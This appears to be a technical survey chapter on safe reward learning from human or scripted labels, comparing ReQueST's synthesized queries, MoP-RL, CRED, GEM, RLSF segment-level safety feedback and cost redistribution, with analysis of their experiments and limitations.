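J is any of the four functions, and the constant λ sets how heavily implausible trajectories are penalized. Suppose one candidate has a disagreement score of 0.37 and a log probability of −2, while another has 0.60 and −10. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.35 and 0.50, so the less realistic trajectory scores higher. At λ = 0.1 they are 0.17 and −0.40, so the more realistic one does. The ranking switches at about λ = 0.03.

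The right value of λ depends on the scale of J as well as on the task. Multiplying all the class values by ten does not change the deployed planner's choices, because every plan's total grows by the same factor. It does change the high-reward and low-reward queries, because their reward scores grow tenfold while the plausibility term stays the same, which has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

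With a finite λ, the search can choose every state in the trajectory as well as the actions, and the states don't have to follow exactly from one another. If the dynamics model's predictions have a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ in each direction, placing a state at a distance δ from the predicted one adds a penalty of λδ²/(2σ²). This penalty is tiny for small departures but grows quickly. In the navigation task, the search could put the point just outside the trap and then just inside it, even if a single step could not quite cover the gap. The labeller would still see two sensible positions, and the classifiers would learn something about where the boundary is.

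The stricter alternative is to choose only the initial state and the actions, and let the dynamics model compute the later states. Reddy and colleagues write this as λ = ∞, because an infinite λ rules out any departure from the model, however informative. For a 50-step trajectory in the unit square, the search then chooses 102 numbers instead of 202. This does not necessarily make the search easier, because the first action now affects all 50 later states, and the gradient used to adjust it has to pass through the dynamics model 50 times. When the search also chooses the states, each one is tied directly only to its neighbours.

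A trajectory that obeys the dynamics model may still be impossible in the real environment. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can take a sharp bend at full speed, a query under λ = ∞ will show the car doing so, and the labeller will call it good. The labels may be correct for the pictures shown, but the deployed planner will use the same faulty model to choose its speed. The reward model can't correct this error because it only learns which states are good, not how to reach them.

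The best trade-off varied across domains in Reddy and colleagues' tests, so λ is another parameter to tune. This is awkward when labels are hard to get, because each value tried may need a fresh set of queries.

### The price of the search

ReQueST optimises each query separately by gradient descent, and the labeller has to wait for it. When a script gives the labels, this uses only computer time. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, reran ReQueST in Car Racing with a person as the labeller. Their computer took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce one 50-step query. Their best ReQueST model, judged on both score and safety, used 75 such queries, or about four hours of waiting.

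Kazantzidis and colleagues replaced the search with a much simpler method. A person drove the car inside the learned simulator, deliberately visiting unsafe places, and the system cut queries from the recordings. Ten episodes took five minutes. The resulting segments scored higher than ReQueST's on a measure of how varied the states within a segment are (25.6 against 14.4), and they covered a wider range of states overall. More varied segments aren't necessarily more useful, because a run of similar states along the edge of the road could be what the classifiers need. The optimised queries also reached a few regions that the driver had missed. The researchers suggest following the driving with a round or so of optimised queries, which seems sensible wherever a person can drive the simulator.

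Another way to save time is to reuse trajectories that the planner has already imagined. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, introduce MoP-RL, which plans by testing batches of action sequences, keeping those with the highest predicted reward and drawing the next batch from around them. The early batches contain plenty of bad behaviour and the last ones contain behaviour with high predicted reward, so together they provide a varied pool of queries without extra planning. MoP-RL picks pairs from this pool by expected information gain, and a labeller chooses the better trajectory in each pair.

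Liu, Datta and colleagues say that ReQueST, unlike MoP-RL, plans with its learned rewards only after learning is complete. That is true of the deployed agent but not quite of the queries, since searching for high predicted reward is already a form of planning with the current reward model. More importantly, they point out that ReQueST needs a label for every transition in the trajectory, whereas MoP-RL needs one answer for each pair. A 50-step query can therefore require dozens of judgements from the labeller, many of them about nearly identical moments.

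CRED, a more recent method for robots, searches over environments as well as trajectories. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested it on delivery navigation and other tasks. It can, for example, replace grass with gravel in a simulated environment if that would make a question more informative. It draws several reward functions from its current belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and looks for the pair whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most. An outer search repeats this in different environments. CRED makes a stronger assumption about rewards than ReQueST does, because it requires them to be a weighted sum of features that the designer lists in advance, such as path length and terrain type. ReQueST's neural classifiers don't need such a list, but they also don't provide a simple distribution over reward functions to draw from.

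### Imagining danger without visiting it

The main reason for this searching is safety. The low-reward queries send an imagined car off the road, so a labeller can mark the transitions "unsafe" without any real car moving.

Unsafe visits can occur while somebody collects data for the dynamics model, while the reward model is learning, and after deployment. ReQueST does not reduce them during data collection. It eliminates them during reward learning, because that stage has no contact with the real environment, and it can reduce them after deployment if the reward model and the dynamics model are both good enough.

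For the point in the unit square, the first number is also zero, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand. For Car Racing, they learned the dynamics from random exploration, and a car that steers at random will end up on the grass. This is harmless in a video game, but with a real vehicle, collecting the dynamics data would cause the crashes that ReQueST avoids during reward learning. MoP-RL has the same problem, since it gathers its dynamics data either with random actions or with an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states, which may well be dangerous.

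Even then, one dataset can serve many tasks and users, because the dynamics data contain no judgements about what is good. Liu, Datta and colleagues make this argument about cost, and it applies equally to accidents. An agent that learned each user's preferences by acting might have to repeat its worst mistakes for every new user, whereas the exploration for a shared dynamics model has to be done only once.

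The data can be collected safely, for instance by recording people who know how to do the task. Rahtz and colleagues did this in their 3D version, where the only safety violations during training were the contractors' mistakes. But a model trained only on driving that stays on the road has to extrapolate to predict what leaving the road looks like. If the prediction is poor, the danger shown in the low-reward queries won't resemble the real danger, and the labeller's "unsafe" labels may not apply to the real one.

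Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which the recordings include past or staged failures, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. For a hazard that can't be staged, such as a cliff, they would treat the area near the edge as unsafe. The planner then has to use the dynamics model to predict that a path leads to the edge, and the reward model has to recognise the edge, but neither model has to represent the fall itself.

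## Experiments with scripted labels in 2D navigation and car racing

Reddy and colleagues ran their simplest control test of ReQueST on the point in the unit square, with its goal and its trap, because a hazard is easy to represent when the state is just two coordinates. They then moved to Car Racing, where the state is an image. They also tried the method on classifying handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. According to the notes that accompany the published code, a synthetic oracle supplied the labels in all three domains.

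### A start on the wrong side of the trap

During training, the point starts at (0, 0), the lower left corner of the square. The goal lies on the diagonal, and the trap lies beyond it, towards the upper right. In the test, the point starts at (1, 1), so the trap is between it and the goal. The goal, the trap and the true reward function are the same as in training.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines adapted from earlier methods. Both baselines draw their queries from real runs in the training environment. One uses random actions, and the other chooses actions to maximise the reward predicted by the current model, much as Christiano and colleagues' agent did.

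Neither the random agent nor the reward-maximising agent is likely to come across the trap. If the random agent moves at full speed, 0.01 per step, and picks a new direction each time, its typical distance from the start after n steps is 0.01 × √n, or about 0.22 after 500 steps. It would typically need 10,000 steps to get as far as 1.0. The reward-maximising agent, as DeepMind explains, finds the goal immediately and then stops exploring.

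A baseline classifier that has seen "neutral" labels near the corner and "good" labels further up the diagonal can fit all its data by rating everything still further up as good, including the trap. DeepMind's heat maps show roughly this pattern. The baseline's predictions are nearly uniform across the square, with no sign of the trap and a goal region that extends too far.

### How the queries move

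ReQueST's early queries are beyond the goal. Later queries are inside the goal and the trap, and the last ones cluster along the boundaries of the two regions.

This order makes sense given the acquisition functions. At first the reward model, like the baselines' models, wrongly classifies an area past the goal as good, so the high-reward queries go there. The script labels them "neutral", or "unsafe" if they happen to hit the trap, which corrects the error. Once the classifiers have roughly located the goal and the trap, high-reward queries should fall in the goal and low-reward queries in the trap. By then the classifiers disagree mainly about the regions' boundaries, so the uncertainty queries go there.

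By the end, the reward model recognised all of the unsafe states, and the agent planning with it never crashed. Reddy and colleagues report a 75% failure rate for the baselines. This seems to refer to crashes, because in DeepMind's charts the baselines' crash rate stays between about 0.7 and 0.9 while their success rate is zero. A reward model that rates the whole square about equally gives the agent little incentive to head for the real goal, and the agent starts right next to the trap.

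A classifier could recognise every unsafe state simply by calling the whole square unsafe. False positives can't have been that widespread, because the agent would then have had no reason to prefer the goal, and ReQueST's agent reached it in most test episodes. In DeepMind's chart, the success rate moves between about 0.6 and 0.8 as the number of queries grows, while the crash rate falls from 0.9 to almost zero. So in about a fifth to two fifths of the episodes, the point neither crashed nor reached the goal, and the low crash rate doesn't mean the task was solved. The point may have kept too far from a trap because the model overestimated the trap's size slightly, or the planner may have failed to find a way round. Either would be a much better outcome than a crash.

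The results come from three random seeds, which are enough to establish a difference as large as 0 versus 0.6, but not a small one. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact rank test cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/20, even if all three runs of one method beat all three runs of another.

### What the navigation test builds in

In these queries, a navigation "trajectory" is a single transition. Reddy and colleagues also set λ, the weight on plausibility, to zero, so the search can ignore the speed limit and move the point anywhere in the square in one step. Because the label depends only on where the transition ends, each query amounts to choosing a location in the square and asking for its label.

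The map is so small that it hardly needs a clever search. Labelling every point once on a grid with a spacing of 0.05, 441 points in all, would locate the trap's edge to within about one grid square. The baselines could not have done this, because they can ask only about states that the agent has visited. ReQueST can ask about any state and also has a good way of choosing among them, and a comparison with real runs cannot separate these two advantages. Comparing ReQueST with queries drawn at random from the square would better test the acquisition functions.

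The hand-written dynamics are also correct apart from the noise, so any failure must come from the reward model or the planner. This makes the results easy to interpret, but the experiments don't test learning a dynamics model, which is probably the hardest part of the method in practice.

ReQueST's advantage depends on the agent starting from a different place in the test than in training. When the starting point is the same, ReQueST does no better than the baselines, and sometimes does worse, according to the paper's appendix. This isn't surprising, because a baseline that starts near the goal gets all its labels from the part of the square that it will later use, whereas ReQueST uses some of its labels on a trap that the agent would never have gone near.

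Reddy and colleagues are open about this and call the shift a sanity check. It is a useful one, because it tests whether the reward model is right about places that the training runs did not reach. But the size of the gap between ReQueST and the baselines depends on how far the researchers moved the start, and they moved it as far as the square allows. The gap therefore doesn't estimate how much ReQueST would help in a task where conditions change a little between training and use.

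This task is also an odd test of safe exploration, because the baselines mostly stay out of the trap during training and crash later for that reason. The navigation test supports the claim that ReQueST can learn about danger without visiting it. It also shows that an agent that has never had an accident may not have been anywhere dangerous. It doesn't measure how many training accidents ReQueST prevents.

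### Car Racing

Car Racing lacks several of these simplifications. The agent sees images, and learned models produce both the images and the way they change. A query is 50 steps long instead of one. It starts from a real frame of the game, the search chooses only the actions, and the dynamics model predicts everything that follows (λ = ∞).

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe the three labels in this game roughly as follows: "good" means reaching a new patch of road, "unsafe" means driving on the grass or the kerb, and "neutral" means staying on road the car has already covered. The "good" label therefore depends on where the car has been as well as where it is now.

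ReQueST did better than the baselines here too. Its reward peaks near 1,700 in DeepMind's chart, while both baselines stay under 1,000. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on the game's true reward, with the same values of +10 for a new patch and −1 for a step on the grass. It reached about 2,800, which they treat as the upper limit for the game, after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. If the episodes in the two papers are of similar length, ReQueST earned about 60% of that limit, with access to the true reward only through labels.

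This is better evidence of competent driving than of safe driving. With those values, a car could spend nine steps on the grass for every new patch it reached and still have a positive total. A high total means the car covered a lot of road, but it doesn't show how often the car left the road.

#### Which queries helped

Reddy and colleagues also removed acquisition functions to see how much each contributed. In Car Racing, the low-reward queries mattered most, probably because no other query type sends the imagined car straight onto the grass. Without clear examples of grass, the classifiers have to extrapolate its reward, and the planner will exploit any overestimate.

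The result may not carry over to other tasks. DeepMind reports that the usefulness of each type of query depended on the domain and on how much data ReQueST had already collected. The effect of data fits the navigation queries, where looking for false goals is valuable at the start and pointless once there are none left. It also suggests that a fixed mixture of the four types is wasteful, although designers have good reason to keep all four if they don't know in advance which will matter. Because the experiments used three seeds, the exact ranking of the four types is less reliable than the finding that the ranking changes.

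#### Why unrealistic queries help in one task and hurt in the other

In the sweep over λ, results were best in navigation when the search ignored the dynamics model, and in Car Racing when the queries had to follow it exactly.

Unrealistic queries in navigation are only very mildly unrealistic, because every pair of coordinates between 0 and 1 is a position that the point could occupy at some time. A jump from one corner to the middle of the trap is impossible in a single step, but the point could eventually get there, so "unsafe" is the correct label. Ignoring the dynamics therefore allows queries about any position without first finding a path to it, and the labels are just as accurate.

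In Car Racing, ReQueST's agent represents each frame as a compressed list of numbers, and most such lists do not correspond to any frame that the game could display. Suppose the list has 32 numbers and real frames use only the middle half of each number's range. Real frames then lie within (1/2)³² of the available space, or about one part in four billion, compared with one part in four for the two coordinates of 2D navigation. An unrestricted search will therefore nearly always end up outside the region that contains real frames, and any label someone can give there will be for an image that the planner never has to evaluate.

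On the project's website, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show queries generated with a looser constraint. Three of the four types look much like the realistic versions, only more extreme. The novelty query changes completely, with the car driving toward the blank white area beyond the edge of the map instead of staying still. This behavior is novel, but a label for it is of very little use.

So the right λ seems to depend on how much of the state space is meaningful, rather than on how accurate the dynamics model is. Navigation does best when the queries are generated without the dynamics model, even though that model is perfect, while Car Racing needs its imperfect model because only the model keeps the queries looking like the game. Most tasks with cameras are presumably closer to Car Racing, so the navigation result is a poor guide to how freely queries should be synthesized for them.

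#### How a script can label a picture

In the 2D navigation task, the script checks whether the point's coordinates fall inside the trap. A script can't check imagined frames of Car Racing this way, because the decoder produces only an image, without the real game's record of where the car is and which patches it has covered. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can simulate human labels on imagined frames in this game, since the true reward function belongs to the real environment and not to the learned one.

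If a query starts from a real frame and consists of a list of actions, a script can replay those actions in the real game and record the reward at each step. This would work with the settings that Reddy and colleagues used in Car Racing, but not for a query with freely chosen states, which would have nothing to replay. The label would, however, describe the replay rather than the trajectory shown in the query. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the car stays on the road through a sharp bend, a person would label the query "good", but the script would label it "unsafe" because the replayed car slides onto the grass.

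The script's label reflects the real dynamics, which a person watching the clip could not know, while the clip shows a car driving normally. If such cases were common, the classifiers would learn that some ordinary-looking stretches of road are dangerous. These errors should be rare in the first few steps after a real frame and more frequent towards the end of a 50-step query, as the model's mistakes build up. In navigation, the script's label would be based on the same information that an attentive person could see.

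### Accept-or-reject labels in a re-implementation

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt ReQueST as a baseline for a different problem. An agent watches one demonstration in which somebody arranges coloured shapes on a 2D surface, then has to achieve the same goal with the shapes in new starting positions. This is difficult because one demonstration fits many goals. If a triangle ends up to the left of a circle and close to a square, the goal could be either of those relations or both.

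The agent can show an oracle an arrangement and ask whether it satisfies the goal. The oracle answers yes or no, and the rebuilt ReQueST has two classes, good and neutral, with no "unsafe" class. The rebuilt version differs from the original in several other ways.

| | Navigation task of Reddy and colleagues | Version of Netanyahu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Good, unsafe, neutral | Accepted, rejected |
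| A query shows | One position of a point | One arrangement of several shapes |
| Where the search can look | Anywhere in the square | Near the previous query, beginning at the end of the demonstration |
| Dynamics | Hand-written | The physics simulator itself |
| Before the first query | No demonstration | Pre-training on one demonstration |

An arrangement scores 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if not, minus 0.02 for each unit of distance the agent moved the shapes. An agent that meets the goal by moving the shapes 10 units in total gets 0.8.

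With a simulated oracle, ReQueST failed in all eight tasks to learn a reward function that carried over to the new environment. Netanyahu and colleagues' method, Graph-based Equivalence Mappings (GEM), did far better. It represents a goal as a set of relations between pairs of shapes and uses each query to test a guess, such as that the square is irrelevant or that only the distance between two circles matters.

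Such a representation limits GEM to a finite list of possible structures. Four shapes form six pairs, and each pair has five options: it can be irrelevant, or relevant with any combination of two allowances (the pair may rotate, or its distance may change). That makes 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible structures, excluding the one in which no pair matters. In principle, 14 answers to perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could identify the right one. GEM needs more than that because it also has to learn what each relation looks like. A general neural network has no comparable list to choose from, and when the oracle rejects an arrangement of four shapes, the rejection doesn't show the network which relation was at fault.

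GEM also gets more training data from each accepted answer. If it infers that a pair may rotate, it can generate any number of rotated copies and train on all of them with the same reward, whereas ReQueST gets one training example per query. A version of GEM that used random queries, without the relations and the copies, also failed on all the tasks. Other partial versions succeeded on some tasks.

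The comparison does not show that ReQueST cannot learn from accept-or-reject labels. The rebuilt version searches outward from the end of the demonstration in small moves, so it can no longer jump to any point, an ability that was probably its biggest advantage in the unit square. There is also no trap to find, so low-reward queries can reveal less. The two methods received very different amounts of training. ReQueST's networks had 1,000 steps of pre-training and then 10 steps for every four queries, while GEM made 5,000 updates for each query. Over 30 queries, that is about 75 steps after pre-training for ReQueST and 150,000 for GEM. More training on so few labels might only have made ReQueST's networks overfit, but the comparison does not show whether it would.

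Netanyahu and colleagues also ran a ninth task with three people in place of the oracle. Each person answered 30 queries from each method, and GEM again performed much better. ReQueST had already failed with an oracle that made no mistakes, so its result here need not be due to human error.

### What an error-free script can establish

A test with perfect labels is most informative when the method fails. If a system cannot learn the task from answers that are always right, the fault must lie in the queries, the reward model, the planner or the amount of data. ReQueST's success in the unit square and in Car Racing shows only that its queries were good enough to teach an agent the task when answered correctly.

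People may not be able to answer these queries reliably. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt by Lang and Baum in 1992 to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that invented its own examples and asked people to classify them. The algorithm tended to ask about images such as a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. Its guarantees assumed correct answers, but people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

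ReQueST's uncertainty queries can cause the same problem, because they move towards the boundaries between classes as learning goes on. A script can easily classify a point 0.001 from the edge of the trap, but a person would struggle to, since that distance is half a pixel on a display 500 pixels wide. Requiring queries to be plausible prevents blurry images, but realistic images can still be borderline cases, such as a car with two wheels on the kerb.

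For such cases, Angluin and colleagues suggest letting the labeller answer "I don't know" and accepting any classification the learner gives those examples. This is reasonable for an image that blurs two digits, since nobody needs to read it. It is less suitable for a trap, because the planner will look for the shortest safe route from (1, 1) to the goal, which runs right along the trap's edge. The three-way label also lacks an "I don't know" option, since "neutral" is a definite answer.

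The damage from borderline errors depends on whether they repeat. If a person's mistakes are independent each time, asking again and taking the majority answer will remove most of them, though this requires more labels. Asking again doesn't help when the person always gives the same wrong answer to the same picture. Angluin and colleagues call such errors persistent and regard them as the harder case in general. For example, a labeller who consistently sees the trap as slightly smaller than it is would give repeatable answers, and an agent trained on them would clip the trap's edge.

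## Experiments with scripted safe-or-unsafe labels on whole segments

ReQueST's labeller judges every transition in a query, whereas Chirra and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) can learn from one safe-or-unsafe label for an entire episode of up to 1,000 steps. RLSF learns a cost function, which is a reward function for safety alone. It assigns 1 to each unsafe state-action pair and 0 to each safe one. The designer supplies the task reward and a limit on the total cost.

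Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent acts in the task and the labeller judges some of its runs. In the second, RLSF refits the cost function to the stored labels and improves the agent's policy with PPO-Lagrangian. This standard algorithm subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple while the agent is over the cost limit. RLSF uses no dynamics model, and the labeller only judges runs the agent has actually carried out.

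### One unsafe state makes the segment unsafe

The labeller first watches a whole run, then judges it in segments of equal length. A segment is unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe states or use their own judgement.

The rule implies a simple formula, quite different from the logistic model of episode labels. If a network gives the states in a segment the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_k of being safe, then

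P(segment is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

The obvious way to train the network is to maximise the likelihood of the labels. A safe segment then adds −log(product) to the loss, and an unsafe segment adds −log(1 − product).

Long segments make this difficult. If each of 100 states has a 0.95 probability of being safe, the product is about 0.006, so the network gives the segment a 99.4% probability of being unsafe without identifying any state as dangerous. An "unsafe" label then has almost no effect on training, because the gradient of the loss with respect to each state's probability is about 0.006. If the probabilities are 0.9999 instead, the product is 0.99 and the same label produces a gradient of about 100. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss with whole-episode labels, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

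RLSF uses a surrogate loss to avoid this problem. For unsafe segments, it replaces 1 − p₁p₂…p_k, the probability that at least one state is unsafe, with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), the probability that every state is unsafe. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per state. In practice, RLSF gives every state its segment's label and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual states.

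Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a good fit. The guarantee is weak because a good fit can also have a high surrogate loss. For the unsafe segment with 100 states at 0.95, the exact loss is 0.006 and the surrogate loss is about 300. The surrogate loss also can't get close to zero if safe states often appear in unsafe segments.

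The exact likelihood may be more usable than this suggests, because training on long products is possible, though not yet reliable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, fit a similar product directly. They sum logarithms, keep each one from falling below −7, and use a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of the run so far. Most of their experiments also had labels every 5 or 20 steps showing whether the run had broken the safety limit yet. With only one label at the end of each episode, the average cost stayed under the limit of 25 in two of the four tasks, narrowly exceeded it in a third (26.6) and was about twice the limit in the fourth (50.8).

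### How safe states get the wrong label

With enough data, the surrogate loss gives each state the score

score = (safe segments containing it) / (all segments containing it)

if each segment contains the state at most once. RLSF treats any score below 0.5 as unsafe. A safe state that has appeared in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones scores 30/80 = 0.375, so RLSF wrongly assigns it a cost of 1.

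Taking a majority wastes information, because under the labelling rule one correct "safe" label proves that every state in the segment is safe, and this state has 30 such labels. If the states were entries in a table, RLSF could mark a state as safe once it had appeared in any safe segment. But sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly, so a neural network has to generalise from similar states. Taking a majority also gives some protection against labelling mistakes.

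The states most at risk of being wrongly scored as unsafe are those that the agent often passes through on its way to something dangerous. With whole-episode labels, these include even the starting position. If an agent always starts in the same place and 50 of its first 80 episodes are unsafe, the starting position scores 0.375. It takes another 21 safe episodes to bring the score above 0.5.

Shorter segments reduce the error because a safe state shares its label with fewer others. When each segment is a single state, the surrogate loss equals the exact loss and the error disappears, but the labeller has to judge every state.

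### Whether the errors are always cautious

According to Chirra and colleagues' proof, RLSF can overestimate the cost of a policy but can't underestimate it, because an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled "safe" and so always scores 0. A policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost function would therefore also stay within it under the true one.

The proof requires correct labels. Occasional random mistakes would do little harm, since an unsafe state scores only about 0.1 if the labeller overlooks it 10% of the time. But a labeller might miss one kind of danger, such as a car following another slightly too closely, more than half the time. RLSF would then mark those states as safe, and the agent could tailgate without penalty.

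The proof also requires every state to appear in the labelled data and the classifier to reach the best possible fit. For a state that no labelled segment contains, the score is 0/0, and a neural network's estimate may be wrong in either direction. Further training tends to correct only costs that are too low, because the agent visits those states and the labeller marks them unsafe. The agent avoids states whose learned cost is too high, so it never gets the labels that would correct them. The remaining errors are therefore mostly cautious, but the agent commits real violations in correcting the underestimates. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop helps explain why their agent became too cautious when RLSF kept only about two rounds of past feedback.

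Low and colleagues ran RLSF again on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was below 6 in five tasks and about 20 in two. In the eighth, a car circling inside a boundary, the average was 33.8 with a standard deviation of 41.7 across eight runs, so some runs must have far exceeded the limit. This doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't apply to labels like the ones used here. The script labelled a run unsafe only once its accumulated cost had passed the limit, so a "safe" stretch could contain as many as 25 unsafe states. People may well tolerate small violations in the same way.

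### Asking only about unfamiliar states

RLSF limits queries through novelty sampling, which shows the labeller a run only if it contains at least a set number of states unlike any already labelled.

Since two sensor readings are almost never identical, RLSF groups similar ones using SimHash, which multiplies the list of readings by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. With n rows, the matrix gives each state a code of n plus or minus signs, and a state is novel if its code has not appeared in the labelled data. A larger n makes the groups finer and produces more queries. As the agent's behaviour settles, fewer runs contain new codes, so queries become less frequent without a fixed schedule.

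SimHash compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. In the unit square, every position on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) except the origin would have the same code, so a trap directly behind the goal on that diagonal would not count as new once the point had reached the goal. The problem should be much smaller for robots with dozens of sensor readings, but what counts as "novel" still depends on how the designer represents the state.

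Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with choosing runs at random and with choosing the runs with the highest average entropy, meaning those on which the classifier's predictions were closest to 50–50. They tried each alternative with a constant number of queries per round and with a decreasing number. Across three seeds, novelty sampling gave the best results, followed by entropy sampling and then random sampling. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries on average, and the alternatives had budgets of 2,000. In a second comparison, on a pole-balancing task, it used about 3,600 queries, and the alternatives had budgets of 4,000.

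The surrogate loss may put entropy sampling at a disadvantage. The safe state with a score of 0.375 has an entropy of 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and more labels in the same proportions will not change that. Entropy sampling can therefore keep selecting states that the labeller has already seen many times, while novelty sampling switches to states seen less often. The experiment did not include disagreement among several classifiers, which ReQueST uses and which would be less prone to this problem.

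Careful selection of which runs to label may not matter much in many tasks. Low and colleagues tested their own method with 1,000 labelled runs. The average cost stayed within the limit in 10 of 12 tasks when runs were selected at random, and in all 12 when they were selected by the uncertainty of their estimated cost.

### Results on simulated robots and cars

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 robot control tasks and three driving scenarios, with a script giving all the labels. The table compares the average of six RLSF runs with a demanding standard, the best run of PPO-Lagrangian using the true cost.

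| Task | Steps per label | Labels used | Return: RLSF / true cost | Violations: RLSF / true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% of steps |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% / 0.8% of steps |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 4,113 | 2,113 / 2,787 | 0.06% / 0.42% of steps |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% of steps |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7.9 million | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 (limit 40) |
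| Car Goal | 1 | 3.9 million | 24.3 / 27.4 | 41.3 / 41.7 (limit 40) |
| Point Push | 1 | 6.4 million | 2.7 / 6.0 | 30.5 / 26.1 (limit 35) |
| Car Push | 1 | 3.4 million | 1.5 / 3.1 | 27.7 / 20.5 (limit 35) |

In seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF earned at least three quarters of the return of the best run with the true cost. It did worst on the Push tasks, where a robot must push a block to a goal without hitting obstacles, and earned half that return or less. Its violation rate was low in nearly every task. Two methods based on imitating safe runs did much worse overall, even though they received a label for every run. In Point Circle, for instance, they violated the constraint in 11% and 35% of steps.

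The Goal and Push tasks, however, used segments of length one. The script labelled individual states, so these results don't show whether RLSF can work out which part of a longer segment was unsafe. The tasks also required a very large number of labels. In Point Goal, RLSF showed the labeller about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million states. At one label per second, a person would need 91 days without a break to label them.

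Short segments were necessary because the robots touch small obstacles only briefly. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in Point Goal, RLSF overestimated the cost much more than in Point Circle, and performance dropped significantly.

Whole-episode labels worked well in tasks where danger is easy to describe. A robot in Circle is unsafe if it goes more than 0.7 units to the left or right of the centre, and HalfCheetah and Walker2d are unsafe above a certain speed. States beyond such a threshold never appear in a safe episode, so the classifier mainly has to find the threshold. These results are good evidence that RLSF can learn simple limits from under 5,000 labels, but weaker evidence for driving, where danger can depend on several cars at once.

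The driving tests also used one label per state, because an untrained agent drove so badly that nearly every longer segment would have been unsafe and the labels would have contained almost no information. The agent had to get past a blocked road, change lanes, or overtake a slow car with oncoming traffic. The true cost function penalised speeding, driving backwards, leaving the road and getting too close to other vehicles. RLSF had about as few violations as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and far fewer than an agent trained on reward alone, even though that reward included a 100-point penalty for collisions. The episodes lasted up to 100 steps, so RLSF needed up to about 620,000 labels for the blocked road, 350,000 for the lane change and 290,000 for overtaking.

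Low and colleagues have since run a very small trial with a human labeller, who marked whether the simulated HalfCheetah robot fell over within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled runs per seed. In the final evaluation, the robot stayed upright in 15 of 30 runs with RLSF and 20 of 30 with Low and colleagues' method. A difference of five runs could easily be chance. They also did not train on scripted labels for the same task, so the trial can't show how much performance was lost by using a person.

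### Transferring the cost function to another robot

Collecting more labels for a learned cost function may be worthwhile if other robots can use it too. Chirra and colleagues trained one with the Point robot, then used it unchanged to train Doggo, a four-legged robot. To make this possible, they left out sensor readings about the robot's own movement and kept those about its surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles.

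In Circle, Doggo earned a return of 2.00 with the transferred cost function and 2.69 with the true one, and violated the constraint in 0.18% and 0.63% of steps respectively. In Goal, the returns were 1.20 and 1.45, and the costs were 37.3 and 40.9 against a limit of 40. Doggo was slightly safer and slightly less successful with the transferred function, which is consistent with that function being a little too cautious. But Doggo did poorly in Goal even with the true cost function, compared with a return of about 26 for the Point robot. A more capable four-legged robot might reach places where the learned function is less accurate.

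### Stop labels and the steps that led to them

A supervisor watching a car may stop it when something goes wrong, which gives more information than a label on the whole episode. Under RLSF's rule, a perfectly timed stop at step 40 shows that the first 39 steps were safe and that step 40 was not, but it doesn't show which earlier decision caused the trouble. For example, a car that is too close to another at step 40 may have been going too fast since step 25.

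In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) try to spread the blame over those earlier steps. Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no way to get more labels. Each unsafe episode ends at the first unsafe step and has a total cost of 1, and each safe episode has a total cost of 0.

A recurrent network reads an episode one step at a time and predicts its total cost. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction when the network reads that step. The last step's cost also includes a correction that makes the step costs add up to the actual total. If the predictions over a four-step episode that ends in a stop are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the step costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, where the last includes a correction of 0.1. In a safe episode with predictions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the step costs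 are 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The second step has a higher cost because it looked dangerous, and the later steps have negative costs because the episode seemed to recover.

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution doesn't change the best policy, because it keeps each episode's total cost the same. The correction at the last step makes this true even if the network's predictions are useless, so the proof doesn't show that the blame goes to the right steps. The proof also uses undiscounted totals, whereas the training algorithm discounts later costs. With a discount of 1% per step, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of its full value, but the same cost moved to 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.61. Redistribution can therefore make the agent more cautious in practice.

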